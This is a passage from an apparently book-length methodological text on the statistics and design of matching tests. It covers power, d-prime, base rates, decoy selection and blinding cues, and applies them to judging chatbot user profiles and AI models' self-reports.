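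Repeating the test makes a weak ability to match pairs much easier to detect. O'Neill simulated 40 rounds of 16 items with θ at only 4%, meaning the judge knew about one pair in 25. The average was 1.625 correct per round, which would be highly significant because guessing would do that well only about twice in 10,000 attempts.

Nelson (2020), in *On statistical deficiency*, is much more critical of counting correct pairs, calling it "hopelessly underpowered". Nelson compared it with a standard correlation test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship. Counting matches detected the same relationship about 26% of the time with 10 subjects, 10% with 30, and 5% with 100. The gap widens because the correlation estimate becomes more precise as the sample grows, while the number of lucky matches keeps varying by about one.

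Nelson and O'Neill disagree because they assume that judges have different kinds of knowledge. In Nelson's simulations, two rankings of the same subjects are correlated, and a match means that someone has the same rank in both. A judge who ranks the 40th most pessimistic person 43rd out of 100 is nearly right but scores nothing. O'Neill assumes that the judge recognises some pairs outright. A profile that says someone apologises before asking for anything might allow this, whereas "somewhat more anxious than average" only rules out some candidates. If most of the profiles are of the vaguer kind, the experimenter should collect ratings or rankings instead of a single pairing.

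A compromise is to let the judge name several candidates. In *A Proposed Variation of the Matching Technique*, Weinberg, Fluckiger and Tripp (1960) had judges select the K most likely matches for each item and counted a success if the true match was among them. With ten descriptions and K = 3, a guesser averages three successes instead of one. Weinberg and colleagues published tables of the scores needed for significance.

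Chapman's table shows only whether judges did better than guessing. Psychologists in the 1930s also wanted to measure how strongly the judges' pairings were associated with the true ones, so in *The evaluation of the matching method* Vernon, Allport's co-author on the handwriting studies, preferred the contingency coefficient for more complex tests: C = √(χ²/(N + χ²)). N is the number of pairings, and χ² measures how far the judges' pairings depart from what would be expected if they were unrelated to the true ones. C is zero when there is no association and increases with its strength. It can also be used when judges give second choices or when the numbers of descriptions and subjects differ.

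### Picking one from several

In a pick-one test with k options, a guesser is right with probability 1/k. If there are N independent trials, the probability of exactly x correct answers comes from the binomial formula:

P(x correct) = [N!/(x!(N − x)!)] × (1/k)ˣ × (1 − 1/k)ᴺ⁻ˣ

With five options and 20 trials, a judge who guesses will get four correct on average. Guessing produces seven or more correct answers 8.7% of the time and eight or more 3.2% of the time, so a judge needs at least eight to beat chance at the 5% significance level.

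Twenty trials are enough to detect a judge who is right most of the time, but many useful profiles will do less well than that. Suppose users can pick their own profile from five 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The usual calculation asks how many trials would give an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided 5% test. The score has to be 1.645 standard errors above chance to pass the test, and the true rate has to be another 0.842 standard errors above that threshold to pass it 80% of the time. This gives:

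N = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.842 × √(0.3 × 0.7)) / (0.3 − 0.2)]² ≈ 109

The experimenter needs about 110 independent trials according to the formula, which uses a normal approximation. An exact calculation gives a number nearer 120 because scores have to be whole numbers. Smaller effects require more trials. If the true rate were 25%, the formula would give about 420.

Comparing two chatbots takes more trials than comparing one with chance, because both scores are uncertain. If one chatbot's profiles score 30% and another's score 20%, detecting the difference would take about 230 trials for each. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can calculate the number of trials needed, or estimate it by simulation when the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

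All this assumes that judges get no feedback during the test. Diaconis and Graham (1981) analysed card guessing in which the guesser sees each card after guessing its colour. Without feedback, someone guessing the colours of 20 cards, half of them red, will get 10 right on average. Seeing each card lets them always name whichever colour has more cards left, which raises the average to 12.3. Similarly, a judge who learns that a profile belonged to an earlier user can rule it out for later ones. The simplest way to prevent this is to withhold all results until the end.

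### Yes or no

A yes-or-no test produces a hit rate, the share of true pairs to which the judge says yes, and a false-alarm rate, the share of false pairs to which the judge says yes. In tests of a model's internal states, the false pairs are usually sham trials, run like the others except that the experimenter changes nothing.

A hit rate means little by itself. One judge might accept 70% of true pairs and 30% of false ones, while a more lenient judge accepts 90% and 60%. The lenient judge has more hits but is no better at telling the pairs apart. The usual measure of this ability is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

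d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The strict judge's d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05, and the lenient judge's is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A judge who says yes equally often to true and false pairs has a d′ of zero. The measure assumes that the judge's impressions of true and false pairs follow normal curves of equal width. It has no finite value if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

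If the judge rates each pair instead of answering yes or no, the experimenter can use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off for saying yes. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen true pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. A d′ of 1.05 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, so a judge with that ability should be right in about 77% of pick-one trials with two options.

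Neither d′ nor AUROC depends on how common true pairs are. That makes them good for comparing experiments but misleading as a guide to practical use. A judge with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 2.9 and an AUROC of about 0.98. The last column below shows this judge's precision, the share of yes answers that are right.

| True pairs among 10,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
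|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

This judge looks excellent in a laboratory test where half the pairs are true. But if someone used it to search 10,000 accounts for the ten that belong to people in a set of profiles, nearly all the matches would be wrong. An experimenter should therefore report precision at the base rate expected in actual use, as well as at the test's base rate.

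### A hundred judges and one subject

Adding judges can't make up for testing only one user. Suppose 100 judges each see Ana and the same five profiles, and 60 pick hers. Guessing would give about 20, so a binomial test with 100 trials would show overwhelming evidence against guessing. But most judges may pick the warmest paragraph regardless of the user. There was a one-in-five chance that it would be Ana's, and if it was, those judges all succeeded for the same irrelevant reason.

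Vernon (1936), in *A note on the standard error in the contingency matching technique*, pointed out that a matching result has two standard errors, one for variation among judges and another for variation among subjects. Vernon recommended that the number of judges and the number of sets of material each be at least 100 when multiplied by the number of items in a set. With sets of five, that means at least 20 judges and 20 different sets.

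It is tempting to ignore this when the judges are language models, because extra judges are so cheap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. The models often made the same mistakes, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

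effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote on one dataset and better on the others.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open-weight models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In one batch of 100 response pairs, counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a difference of 2.03 standard errors, which is just significant, but counting each pair once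 gave 1.52, which is not.

These models weren't matching profiles to people, so the correlations in a matching test could be lower or higher. An experimenter who uses several models as judges should still measure the correlation rather than assume it is zero.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated answers to each question and counting the average as one observation. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one six times reduces the variance of the overall score by five-ninths. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, but adding new questions can.

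A permutation test works well when there are many judges and few subjects. The experimenter keeps all the judges' answers and shuffles the answer key, so that Ana's profile now counts as Bo's, Bo's as Carla's, and so on. The experimenter then scores the answers again, and repeats this for every possible key or for several thousand random ones. The p-value is the share of keys, including the true one, that give a score at least as high as the true key does. If judges tend to prefer warm paragraphs, they will prefer them under every key, so this habit can't produce a misleadingly small p-value. With four subjects there are only 24 keys, so the p-value can't go below 1/24, no matter how many judges get everything right.

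The same idea works for ratings. Goldstein and Rinott, in *A Permutation Test For Matching and its Asymptotic Distribution*, give the example of an instructor who wants to know whether students seated in pairs copied from each other. Any two exam papers will be somewhat alike because the students took the same course, but nobody knows in advance how alike. The instructor can compare how similar neighbours' papers are with how similar the same papers are when paired at random. User profiles also share a lot of material, so an experimenter can have judges rate how well every profile fits every user, then check whether the true pairs have a higher total rating than random pairings.

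With more subjects, the alternative is a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much results vary from subject to subject and from judge to judge. For a pick-one test it might be:

log-odds of a correct answer = b + subject effect + judge effect

The subject effect is higher for people who are easy to match, and the judge effect is higher for judges who are good at matching. The experimenter compares b with the log-odds of a correct guess, which for five options is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* how to set up such models when both the participants and the things they judge are samples from larger groups. They warn that leaving out the random effect for either one can seriously inflate the number of false positives, and they suspect that this explains many failed replications in psychology.

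Mixed models need a reasonable number of subjects. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, found that software fitting one to right-or-wrong scores can estimate the variation between groups as zero, and the analysis then ignores that variation. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, reports that another common correction, cluster-robust standard errors, needs about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. The permutation test is safer for a dozen subjects or fewer.

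### Putting a ceiling on the effect

If a test finds no significant difference from chance, the judges might have no relevant information, or the test might have been too small to detect its effect. An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out an effect that large.

Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot's user profiles are worthless unless users can pick their own from five at least 30% of the time. In 200 independent trials, users pick correctly 42 times, or 21%. The standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is 21 + 1.645 × 2.9, or about 26%. The developer can reject a true rate of 30%, although 25% remains possible. With only eight correct answers in 40 trials, the upper limit would have been slightly above 30%, and the developer could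 not have rejected a true rate of 30%.

A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, to rule out scores meaningfully below chance, but in matching tests the upper limit is usually the one that matters. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a true rate of 30% when users are guessing, the experimenter needs about 120 trials, slightly more than for detecting that rate.

### What to put in writing first

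Many of these choices can turn a failure into a success if the experimenter makes them after seeing the results. Preregistration means putting them in a dated document, preferably a public one, before anyone looks at the data. For a test of chatbot profiles it should cover at least the following:

- The format, the number of options, and how many subjects and judges there will be. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops as soon as it is significant will get far more than 5% false positives.
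- Which score decides the result. Ertel's most favourable count from Carlson's data included second choices, and a plan should say whether those count.
- What happens to missing answers. Language models sometimes refuse to choose or pick two options, and dropping those trials can give a different score from counting them as wrong.
- The unit of analysis and the exact test, with a fallback in case the mixed model doesn't fit properly.
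- The smallest effect that would matter, so that a score near chance can count against the profiles.
- Every comparison the experimenter intends to make. Comparing four models with each other takes six tests, and in a simulation by Mandujano Reyes in which all four were equally good, at least one of the six came out significant 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, brought this down to about 4%.

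Hossain and colleagues preregistered the prediction that judges from the same model family would share more errors than judges from different families. One dataset supported this and another showed the reverse. Because the prediction was on record, they could not report only the dataset that agreed with it. An experimenter can still run unplanned analyses, such as the analysis of the 17 professional astrologers, but should label them as exploratory and test any interesting result on new subjects.

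## Choosing subjects and decoys: base rates, stereotypes and how alike the set is

How much a true statement helps a judge depends on its base rate (the share of the population it fits) and on which decoys the experimenter picks.

### What a true statement is worth

Suppose a judge who knows five users reads a one-line profile of one of them, Carla. The line is certainly true of Carla and true of a share q of other users, and the four decoys are users drawn at random. The judge rules out everyone the line doesn't fit and guesses among the rest. If b decoys fit, the judge is right with probability 1/(b + 1). Averaging over the binomial probabilities of b gives:

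expected score = Σ C(4, b) × qᵇ × (1 − q)⁴⁻ᵇ / (b + 1) = (1 − (1 − q)⁵) / (5q)

Forer's students accepted, on average, nearly 80% of his statements as true of themselves. Suppose a description always fits its true subject and fits each of four decoys independently with probability q, and the judge picks at random among the candidates it fits. If q is 0.8, close to Forer's figure, all four decoys fit 41% of the time and the judge's expected score is 25%, compared with 20% by chance. An experimenter would need more than 400 trials to detect that difference reliably. If q is 0.1, the expected score is 82%.

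| The profile | Expected score, one in five | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, q = 0.8 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| One statement, q = 0.5 | 39% | 2 | 1 |
| One statement, q = 0.1 | 82% | 10 | 3.3 |
| One statement, q = 0.01 | 98% | 100 | 6.6 |
| Ten independent statements, each with q = 0.8 | 81% | 9.3 | 3.2 |

The likelihood ratio, here 1/q, is how often a statement fits its own subject divided by how often it fits someone else. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, in bits. Each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, and the bits from independent statements add up. Narrowing a million users down to about one takes 20 bits, or about 62 independent statements with q = 0.8. This also shows why precision is so poor when true pairs are rare.

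Ten statements that each fit 80% of people all fit the same person only 11% of the time. If all ten are certain to be true of the subject, together they are nearly as informative as one unusual statement. But a writer who knew nothing about the subject would get all ten right only 11% of the time. Each of that writer's statements would have the same 80% chance of fitting the subject as of fitting anyone else, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would provide zero bits of information.

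Most real profiles fall in between. If a writer's statements fit their subjects 90% of the time and other people 80% of the time, a statement that fits a candidate has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13. One that doesn't fit has a ratio of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, so a misfit is stronger evidence than a fit. But a judge who ruled people out for a single misfit would wrongly reject the true subject of a ten-statement profile 65% of the time. Adding up the evidence for each candidate works better.

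Correlated statements carry less information together than the sum of their separate bits. Calling someone pessimistic, prone to worry and easily disheartened makes much the same point three times. If Carla's ten statements were five pairs, with both statements in a pair always true or false together, the expected score would fall from 81% to 53%. If all ten always went together, it would be 25%, the same as for one statement. Unusual combinations carry more information. Two statements that each fit 80% of people, but both fit only 60%, rule out more people than two independent ones, which would both fit 64%. The experimenter can allow for these effects by asking a few hundred people from the same population to mark every statement, then counting how many accept the whole profile.

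Evans, Carlyle and Paz (2023), in *Rigorous idiography*, give an example of a study that didn't allow for base rates. Daffern and colleagues examined whether incidents caused by patients in a high-security forensic unit resembled the patients' original offences. They described each offence and incident using a list of 86 descriptors and counted a match if the two shared at least four. Of 97 incidents, 60 matched the patient's own offence. Evans and colleagues point out that this could easily have happened by chance, because there were so many descriptors and many were fairly common. For instance, if every descriptor applied independently to 22% of offences and 22% of incidents, two records from unrelated patients would share at least four about 60% of the time. Evans and colleagues suggest giving raters the offences and one incident per patient, and asking them to match each incident to an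 offence.

### Success from group membership alone

A judge can also succeed with a profile that shows little insight into the person. Suppose Deniz once asked a chatbot to draft a lesson plan, and her profile correctly says that she is a teacher. If 2% of users are teachers, a judge will pick her out from four random decoys 96% of the time, even if the rest of the profile could describe anyone. If the decoys are four other teachers, the judge will succeed only 20% of the time. Similarly, a profile that reveals only someone's sex and which quarter of the age range they belong to fits about one person in eight. A judge using it will succeed 78% of the time against random decoys, but will do no better than guessing against people of the same sex and age.

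In 1952 the psychologist P. F. Secord published a two-page note on the problem of homogeneous and heterogeneous sets in matching studies of personality. Weinberg and colleagues cite it in proposing their own variation of the method. Subjects in a homogeneous set resemble each other, while those in a heterogeneous set differ widely. The same descriptions and judges can produce a high score on a heterogeneous set and a chance score on a homogeneous one, so a score means little unless the reader knows who was in the set.

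Sets of dissimilar people can also hide real differences between profiles. If the profile that reveals only sex and age also included one personal detail that fits 30% of people in every sex-and-age group, its expected score would rise from 78% to 93% against random decoys, and from 20% to 55% against decoys of the same sex and age.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, found a similar pattern using a sorting program instead of judges. They had a DeepSeek model play five invented characters, each from a standard profile and a cut-down one, and gave each version a personality questionnaire 300 times. A clustering program then tried to separate the unlabelled results of two characters at a time. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for random sorting. Four of the five pairs tested scored at least 0.95 even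 with the cut-down profiles. The remaining pair, whose average results were closest together, rose from 0.08 with the cut-down profiles to 0.92 with the standard ones. Testing only the four easy pairs would have suggested that the extra detail hardly mattered.

Language models seem especially likely to produce profiles that describe a group rather than an individual. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared people's survey answers with those of models playing people with the same characteristics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% among models. A model that works out a user's politics and fills in the rest from stereotypes may write a profile that seems detailed but contains only one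 fact about the user, their politics. If the judge is a model with the same stereotypes, it may well treat the stereotyped details as confirmation.

### Cronbach's separation of stereotype from insight

Psychologists who studied empathy in the early 1950s often asked a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, and treated small errors as a sign of sensitivity to that person. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that preceded a well-known journal article of 1955, showed that the error combines four components:

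- Elevation is whether the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall.
- Differential elevation is how well the judge knows which people tend to give higher answers in general.
- Stereotype accuracy is how well the judge knows the average answer to each question, such as that most people admit to being critical of themselves.
- Differential accuracy is how well the judge knows where a particular person departs from what those averages would predict.

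To isolate the last component, the experimenter subtracts the average prediction for that person and the average prediction for that question from each prediction, then adds back the overall average. The experimenter does the same to the real answers and compares the results. Cronbach tried the analysis on eight job candidates at Cornell who had interviewed each other and predicted each other's reactions. Their predictions of how answers varied from question to question correlated with the truth at more than 0.7 on average, but the correlations for telling people apart were generally low. Cronbach stressed that eight people are too few to generalise from, but *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions* found a similar imbalance. People's ratings of a new acquaintance followed the average person's profile with a coefficient of 0.64 and the acquaintance's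 distinctive profile with a coefficient of only 0.12.

Controlling for stereotype accuracy can change a study's conclusion. Snodgrass had found that bosses judged how subordinates saw themselves more accurately than subordinates judged how bosses saw themselves. Kenny and colleagues showed that stereotype accuracy could produce this pattern. When they controlled for it, the subordinates were generally more accurate than their bosses.

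A matching test removes some of the problem, because knowing how the average user answers can't help anyone tell users apart. But stereotypes about groups can still help. If a set mixes teachers and lorry drivers, knowing what teachers are usually like counts as differential accuracy, because it predicts how some members of the set differ from the average. The same knowledge doesn't help with matching if everyone in the set is a teacher, because it then describes the average. Secord's problem and Cronbach's are therefore closely related, because what counts as a stereotype depends on who is in the set.

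Cronbach's algebra also shows why error scores and matching scores can disagree. Suppose people's true answers to a question have a standard deviation of σ, and a judge's predictions have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the truth. Once the averages are right, the mean squared error is:

σ² + s² − 2rsσ

The error is smallest when s = rσ, so a judge whose correlation is 0.4 should make predictions only 40% as spread out as the real answers, which gives an error of 0.84σ². If the same judge makes predictions as spread out as the real answers, the error is 1.2σ², which is worse than the σ² from predicting that everyone is average. A writer who describes everyone as average would therefore get a better error score than this judge, although nobody could match those descriptions to anyone. Cronbach concluded that a teacher who knows little about individual pupils should treat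 them much alike.

The same distinction matters for digital twins, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had a large file of the person's earlier answers with twins that had only demographic facts or nothing. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the accuracy figures, averaged over 164 outcomes:

| What the twin knew about the person | Accuracy |
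|---|---|
| Full file | 0.748 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| Random answers, for comparison | 0.629 |

The full-file twins' 75% accuracy is weak evidence of knowledge of the individual, because a twin given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full-file twin's advantage over random answers. The correlation across people between the full-file twins' answers and the real ones averaged only about 0.2. Since that is above zero, the twins might still beat chance in a matching test with enough questions.

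Other results look better for detailed files. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes agents built from people's rich accounts of themselves. The agents predicted those people's answers about 85% as consistently as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A figure like this needs the same comparison with a twin given no information about the person, because people are fairly predictable on average.

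### Choosing the decoys

Researchers who test whether programs can recognise an author or speaker have a similar problem with topic, so they make the decoys harder in steps. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022), a program is given one piece of writing and has to choose which of two others is by the same author. The decoy is a random text, a text from the same domain (such as the same Reddit forum), or a text from the same conversation.

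*Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) uses yes-or-no trials in which two telephone transcripts come from either the same speaker (a true pair) or different speakers (a false pair). At the base level, topics are left to chance. At the hard level, true pairs are on different topics and false pairs are on the same topic. At the harder level, false pairs are the two sides of a single call. True pairs shared 11.6% of their nouns at the base level and false pairs 8.9%, so a judge who looked for shared words would do slightly better than chance. At the harder level, the figures were 11.2% and 20.3%, so the same judge would do worse than chance. A score below chance therefore suggests that the judges are relying on topic.

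For user profiles, an experimenter might choose decoys for Deniz, a teacher in her thirties, in these ways:

| Decoys | If judges do well | If judges score at chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random users | The profile contains some information about her, though it may be only her job | The judges found nothing usable in the profile |
| Teachers of her age and sex | The profile contains something beyond those facts | Any success with random decoys probably came from group membership |
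| Users who asked the chatbot about the same topics | The profile contains more than a summary of what she talked about | The profile may only repeat her topics |
| Near-twins, the users whose questionnaire answers are most like hers | The profile captures small individual differences | The profile is too coarse, or nobody could tell these users apart |

The best design tests the same profiles with the same judges against random, matched and near-twin decoys in turn. Suppose the scores are 85%, 45% and 21%, with chance at 20% each time. The profiles then contain a lot of information about groups and some about individuals within them, but not enough to separate people who are very alike. If the scores were instead 85%, 22% and 20%, the developer could claim to have inferred demographics and little else.

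Matching decoys to the subject on a characteristic removes that characteristic from the test, which isn't always fair. *Speaker Verification in Agent-Generated Conversations* (2024) found that programs' scores fell at each harder level, but argues that topic can reflect personal characteristics. A person who keeps asking about beekeeping is probably a beekeeper, and that may be all a bookshop needs to know to recommend books. But if a developer claims that the profiles give psychological insight, the experimenter should match on topic. Experimenters should choose decoys to suit the claim being tested, and preregister the choice.

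If the decoys are near-twins, picked as the four people most like Deniz, she will tend to be in the middle of the set, and a judge could find her without reading the profile by choosing the person whom the others most resemble. The experimenter can prevent this by sorting users into groups of five similar people, then making each of the five the target in turn. Descriptions written by the users' close friends can serve as a positive control. If judges can't match those either, the people in the set are too alike for the test to provide evidence about the chatbot. The same considerations apply to a profile swap, where the replacement can come from a stranger or a near-twin.

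An experimenter who has already collected ratings of every profile against every user can still control for groups. In a permutation test, the experimenter shuffles the answer key only among users of the same sex, age band and occupation. The true pairs are then compared only with other pairings within those groups, so getting the group right no longer helps. Personality researchers make a similar correction to their scores. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) compared 4,115 people's self-ratings with ratings by someone who knew them well. In two of their four national samples, they first converted each score to its difference from the average for people of the same sex and age group (under or over 30). This removed most of what a rater could have guessed from age and sex.

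### When the subjects are AI models

A company trains a base model on a huge amount of text and then trains it further to make one or more chatbots, so chatbots made from the same base model share most of what they have learned. They are near-twins in the same sense as similar users. Some are even more alike, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of a single model.

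Suppose a model's self-report identifies its family but not which member of the family it is. If all four decoys come from other companies, a judge can pick the right model every time. If two of the decoys are from the same family as the model, the judge will be right a third of the time, and if all four are, a fifth. A high score in a test that compares one model from each company may therefore show only that the judge can tell the companies apart. Many statements don't even distinguish between companies. Most chatbots will say that they try to be helpful and honest and are uncertain about their own experience, so those statements have a base rate near 100% and give the judge almost no information.

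When the subject is a model, the decoys can become gradually more similar to it, starting with models from other companies, then models of similar size and date from the same company, and finally models descended from the same base model. At this last stage, matching may be no better than chance simply because the models are alike, even if their reports are true. The experimenter should therefore first check that the models behave differently, by recording what they choose when offered the same tasks. Alternatively, the experimenter can train copies of one base model to have different preferences.

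Families also reduce the number of independent subjects. If the judges are recognising families rather than individual models, twenty models from five families may provide little more evidence than five models. Shuffling the answer key only within families solves this, provided each family has enough models. With four models in each of the five families, there are almost eight million possible keys. With two in each, there are only 32, so even a perfect set of matches gives a p-value of about 3%.

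## Keeping the judges blind: cues that give the answer away, and who should judge

Good decoys don't help if the judge can find the target without using the description. This happened in a set of matching tests of extrasensory perception in the 1970s, and critics and defenders of the tests argued about it for more than a decade.

### Dates in the transcripts

Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, physicists at SRI International, were testing what they called remote viewing. One experimenter drove to a randomly chosen place, such as a church or a marina. In the laboratory, a subject tried to describe the place into a tape recorder and sketch it, while another experimenter, who didn't know the destination either, asked questions. The experimenters then took the subject to see the site. At the end of the series, a judge visited every site and ranked how well each typed transcript fitted it. The most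 successful subject, a former police commissioner called Pat Price, did nine sessions. The judge ranked the right transcript first at seven of the nine sites, compared with about one expected from guessing.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, reported that they had repeated the experiments without success. They also gave an ordinary explanation for Price's score, which was that a judge could put the transcripts in order using remarks about dates and earlier sessions, such as the experimenter's "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you". SRI had also given its main judge, Arthur Hastings, the list of sites in the order of the visits. According to Marks (1982), in *Remote Viewing Revisited*, Puthoff denied this in a 1978 letter but conceded it in 1980, calling it an error.

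Marks and Kammann tested the cues and the descriptions separately. They gave judges in New Zealand, 12,000 km from the sites, only the list of sites and the revealing remarks from Price's transcripts. These judges matched the remarks to the sites as accurately as Hastings had matched the transcripts. Two psychologists then visited the sites with transcripts of the five unpublished sessions, which lacked such remarks, and scored close to chance.

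Marks repeated the cues-only test on six transcripts from another subject, Hella Hammid, and found 24 cues in them. One judge explained that two transcripts came from consecutive visits on one morning, and the map showed a pumpkin patch and a railway bridge close together. Another transcript mentioned the pumpkin field as somewhere the subject had already been, so it had to come after that visit. The judge matched four of the six correctly but swapped the other two, misled because Targ had joked "I'll see you in church" as he left for a merry-go-round. Each judge's score was the sum of the ranks they gave the correct transcripts, so a perfect score would be 6 and guessing would average 21. The three judges in New Zealand scored 8, 8 and 10, and SRI's own judge, who had the full descriptions, scored 9.

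Puthoff and Targ (1979), in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*, replied with a new test by Charles Tart, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis. Tart removed every phrase from Price's transcripts that might hint at their order, then shuffled the transcripts and sites separately. He tried out two judges on five transcripts from another remote-viewing series and chose the one who matched all five; the other matched only one. She gave the correct transcript the highest rating at seven of Price's nine sites, which someone guessing would do about once in 10,000 attempts. Tart suggested that Marks and Kammann's judges had lacked skill or motivation.

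Tart had a point, because Marks and Kammann had not shown that their two psychologists could match anything, and five transcripts are very few. But he had screened his own judge on remote-viewing transcripts, so she might have been good only at noticing leftover cues. A better screening test would have used descriptions by someone who had seen the sites. Tart also edited the transcripts himself. He knew the right answers and believed in extrasensory perception, so he might have been quicker to cut a doubtful phrase if it didn't fit the site. When the transcripts finally became available in 1985, Marks and a colleague, Christopher Scott, found cues that Tart had missed.

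The National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena*, part of a 1988 review of research that interested the US military, described this dispute as still unsettled but said it had distracted people from a worse flaw. Ray Hyman and J. E. Kennedy had independently pointed out that subjects saw each site before describing the next one. Someone who has just visited Stanford's Hoover Tower is unlikely to describe it again in the next session, so the next description will fit the remaining sites better than it fits the tower. Editing the descriptions can't remove this cue, because it consists of what the subject left out.

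The same problem could easily arise with self-reports. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's internal state in ten ways, one per trial, and asks each time which alteration was made. If the model is told the correct answer after each trial, it could rule out earlier answers, as the card guessers did. Even if it detected nothing, it could then average 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/1, or about 2.9 correct, instead of one. Starting a new conversation for each trial prevents this. For remote viewing, the National Academies recommend a separate set of possible targets for each trial, which would also work here.

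### Names, style and topics

The experimenter should delete the model's name from its self-report, since judges could use it to identify the model. Other models' names have to go too, because models sometimes get their own wrong. When 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?", about 8% of the answers gave a name that didn't match the model. Some of Moonshot's Kimi models almost always called themselves Claude when they made this mistake. A judge might therefore match Kimi's self-report to Claude, or recognise Kimi by the error if they knew about it. The experimenter should also reword the sentences so that the deletions leave no visible gaps, since a judge might guess that the text with the most gaps comes from the model that mentions itself most. To check the editing, the experimenter can ask a separate judge to name the model that wrote each edited text.

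Writing style is much harder to remove. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to recognise which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four smaller models, it was right 96.3% of the time. This fell to 93.0% when the prompts asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. Given just the first token of an answer (a word or part of one), the classifier was right about 50% of the time. Four sizes of the same Qwen model were harder to tell apart, but it was still right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

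The chatbots in that test date from 2024, and the classifier was trained on 10,000 examples from each, more than any human judge will read. But *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also found that each model had its own vocabulary, and described identifying the author as "relatively straightforward". An experimenter should therefore assume that a good judge can tell which model wrote a text.

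Cues that give the answer away matter most when the judge compares a model's self-report with text the same model wrote while working. The judge may match the two by their phrasing and ignore the self-report's content. The best remedy is to replace the model's prose in the evidence with a table of its choices, such as how often it picked debugging over poetry.

The experimenter can also have a third model paraphrase the self-reports, but this may not hide which model wrote them. Sun and colleagues' classifier was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, and it beat chance even on summaries. Repeated paraphrasing may do more. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) reports that classifiers got worse at telling research ideas written by people from those written by models over several rounds of paraphrasing, as the surface markers faded.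 But telling people from models is a different task from telling models apart, and each round may also blur the content the test is meant to measure.

Measuring how much the style helps judges would be safer. The experimenter can ask each model for a text on an irrelevant topic, such as how to cook salmon, paraphrase it in the same way as the self-reports, and have judges match it to the same evidence. If judges score 45% with the salmon recipes and 47% with the self-reports, the self-reports have added little. This works like giving the judges in New Zealand only the cues. Some of the experiments on altered models, described later, include a similar comparison with observers who see only a model's text.

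One chatbot usually writes all the user profiles, so the writer's style doesn't distinguish them, but the user's own words can. Suppose Ana often asks about sourdough and her profile mentions it. A stranger who sees some of her messages will match them to the profile immediately. Decoys with the same topics make this harder. The experimenter can also have the chatbot write the profile from half of Ana's conversations, then show the judge conversations on other topics from the remaining half. To check for leakage, a separate judge can try to match users to lists of the nouns in their profiles. If that judge does nearly as well as judges who see the full profiles, most of the score probably comes from topics.

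### Cues that a short program can find

A judge can use file order, length or the position of an option without reading anything, so the experimenter can simulate such a judge with a few lines of code.

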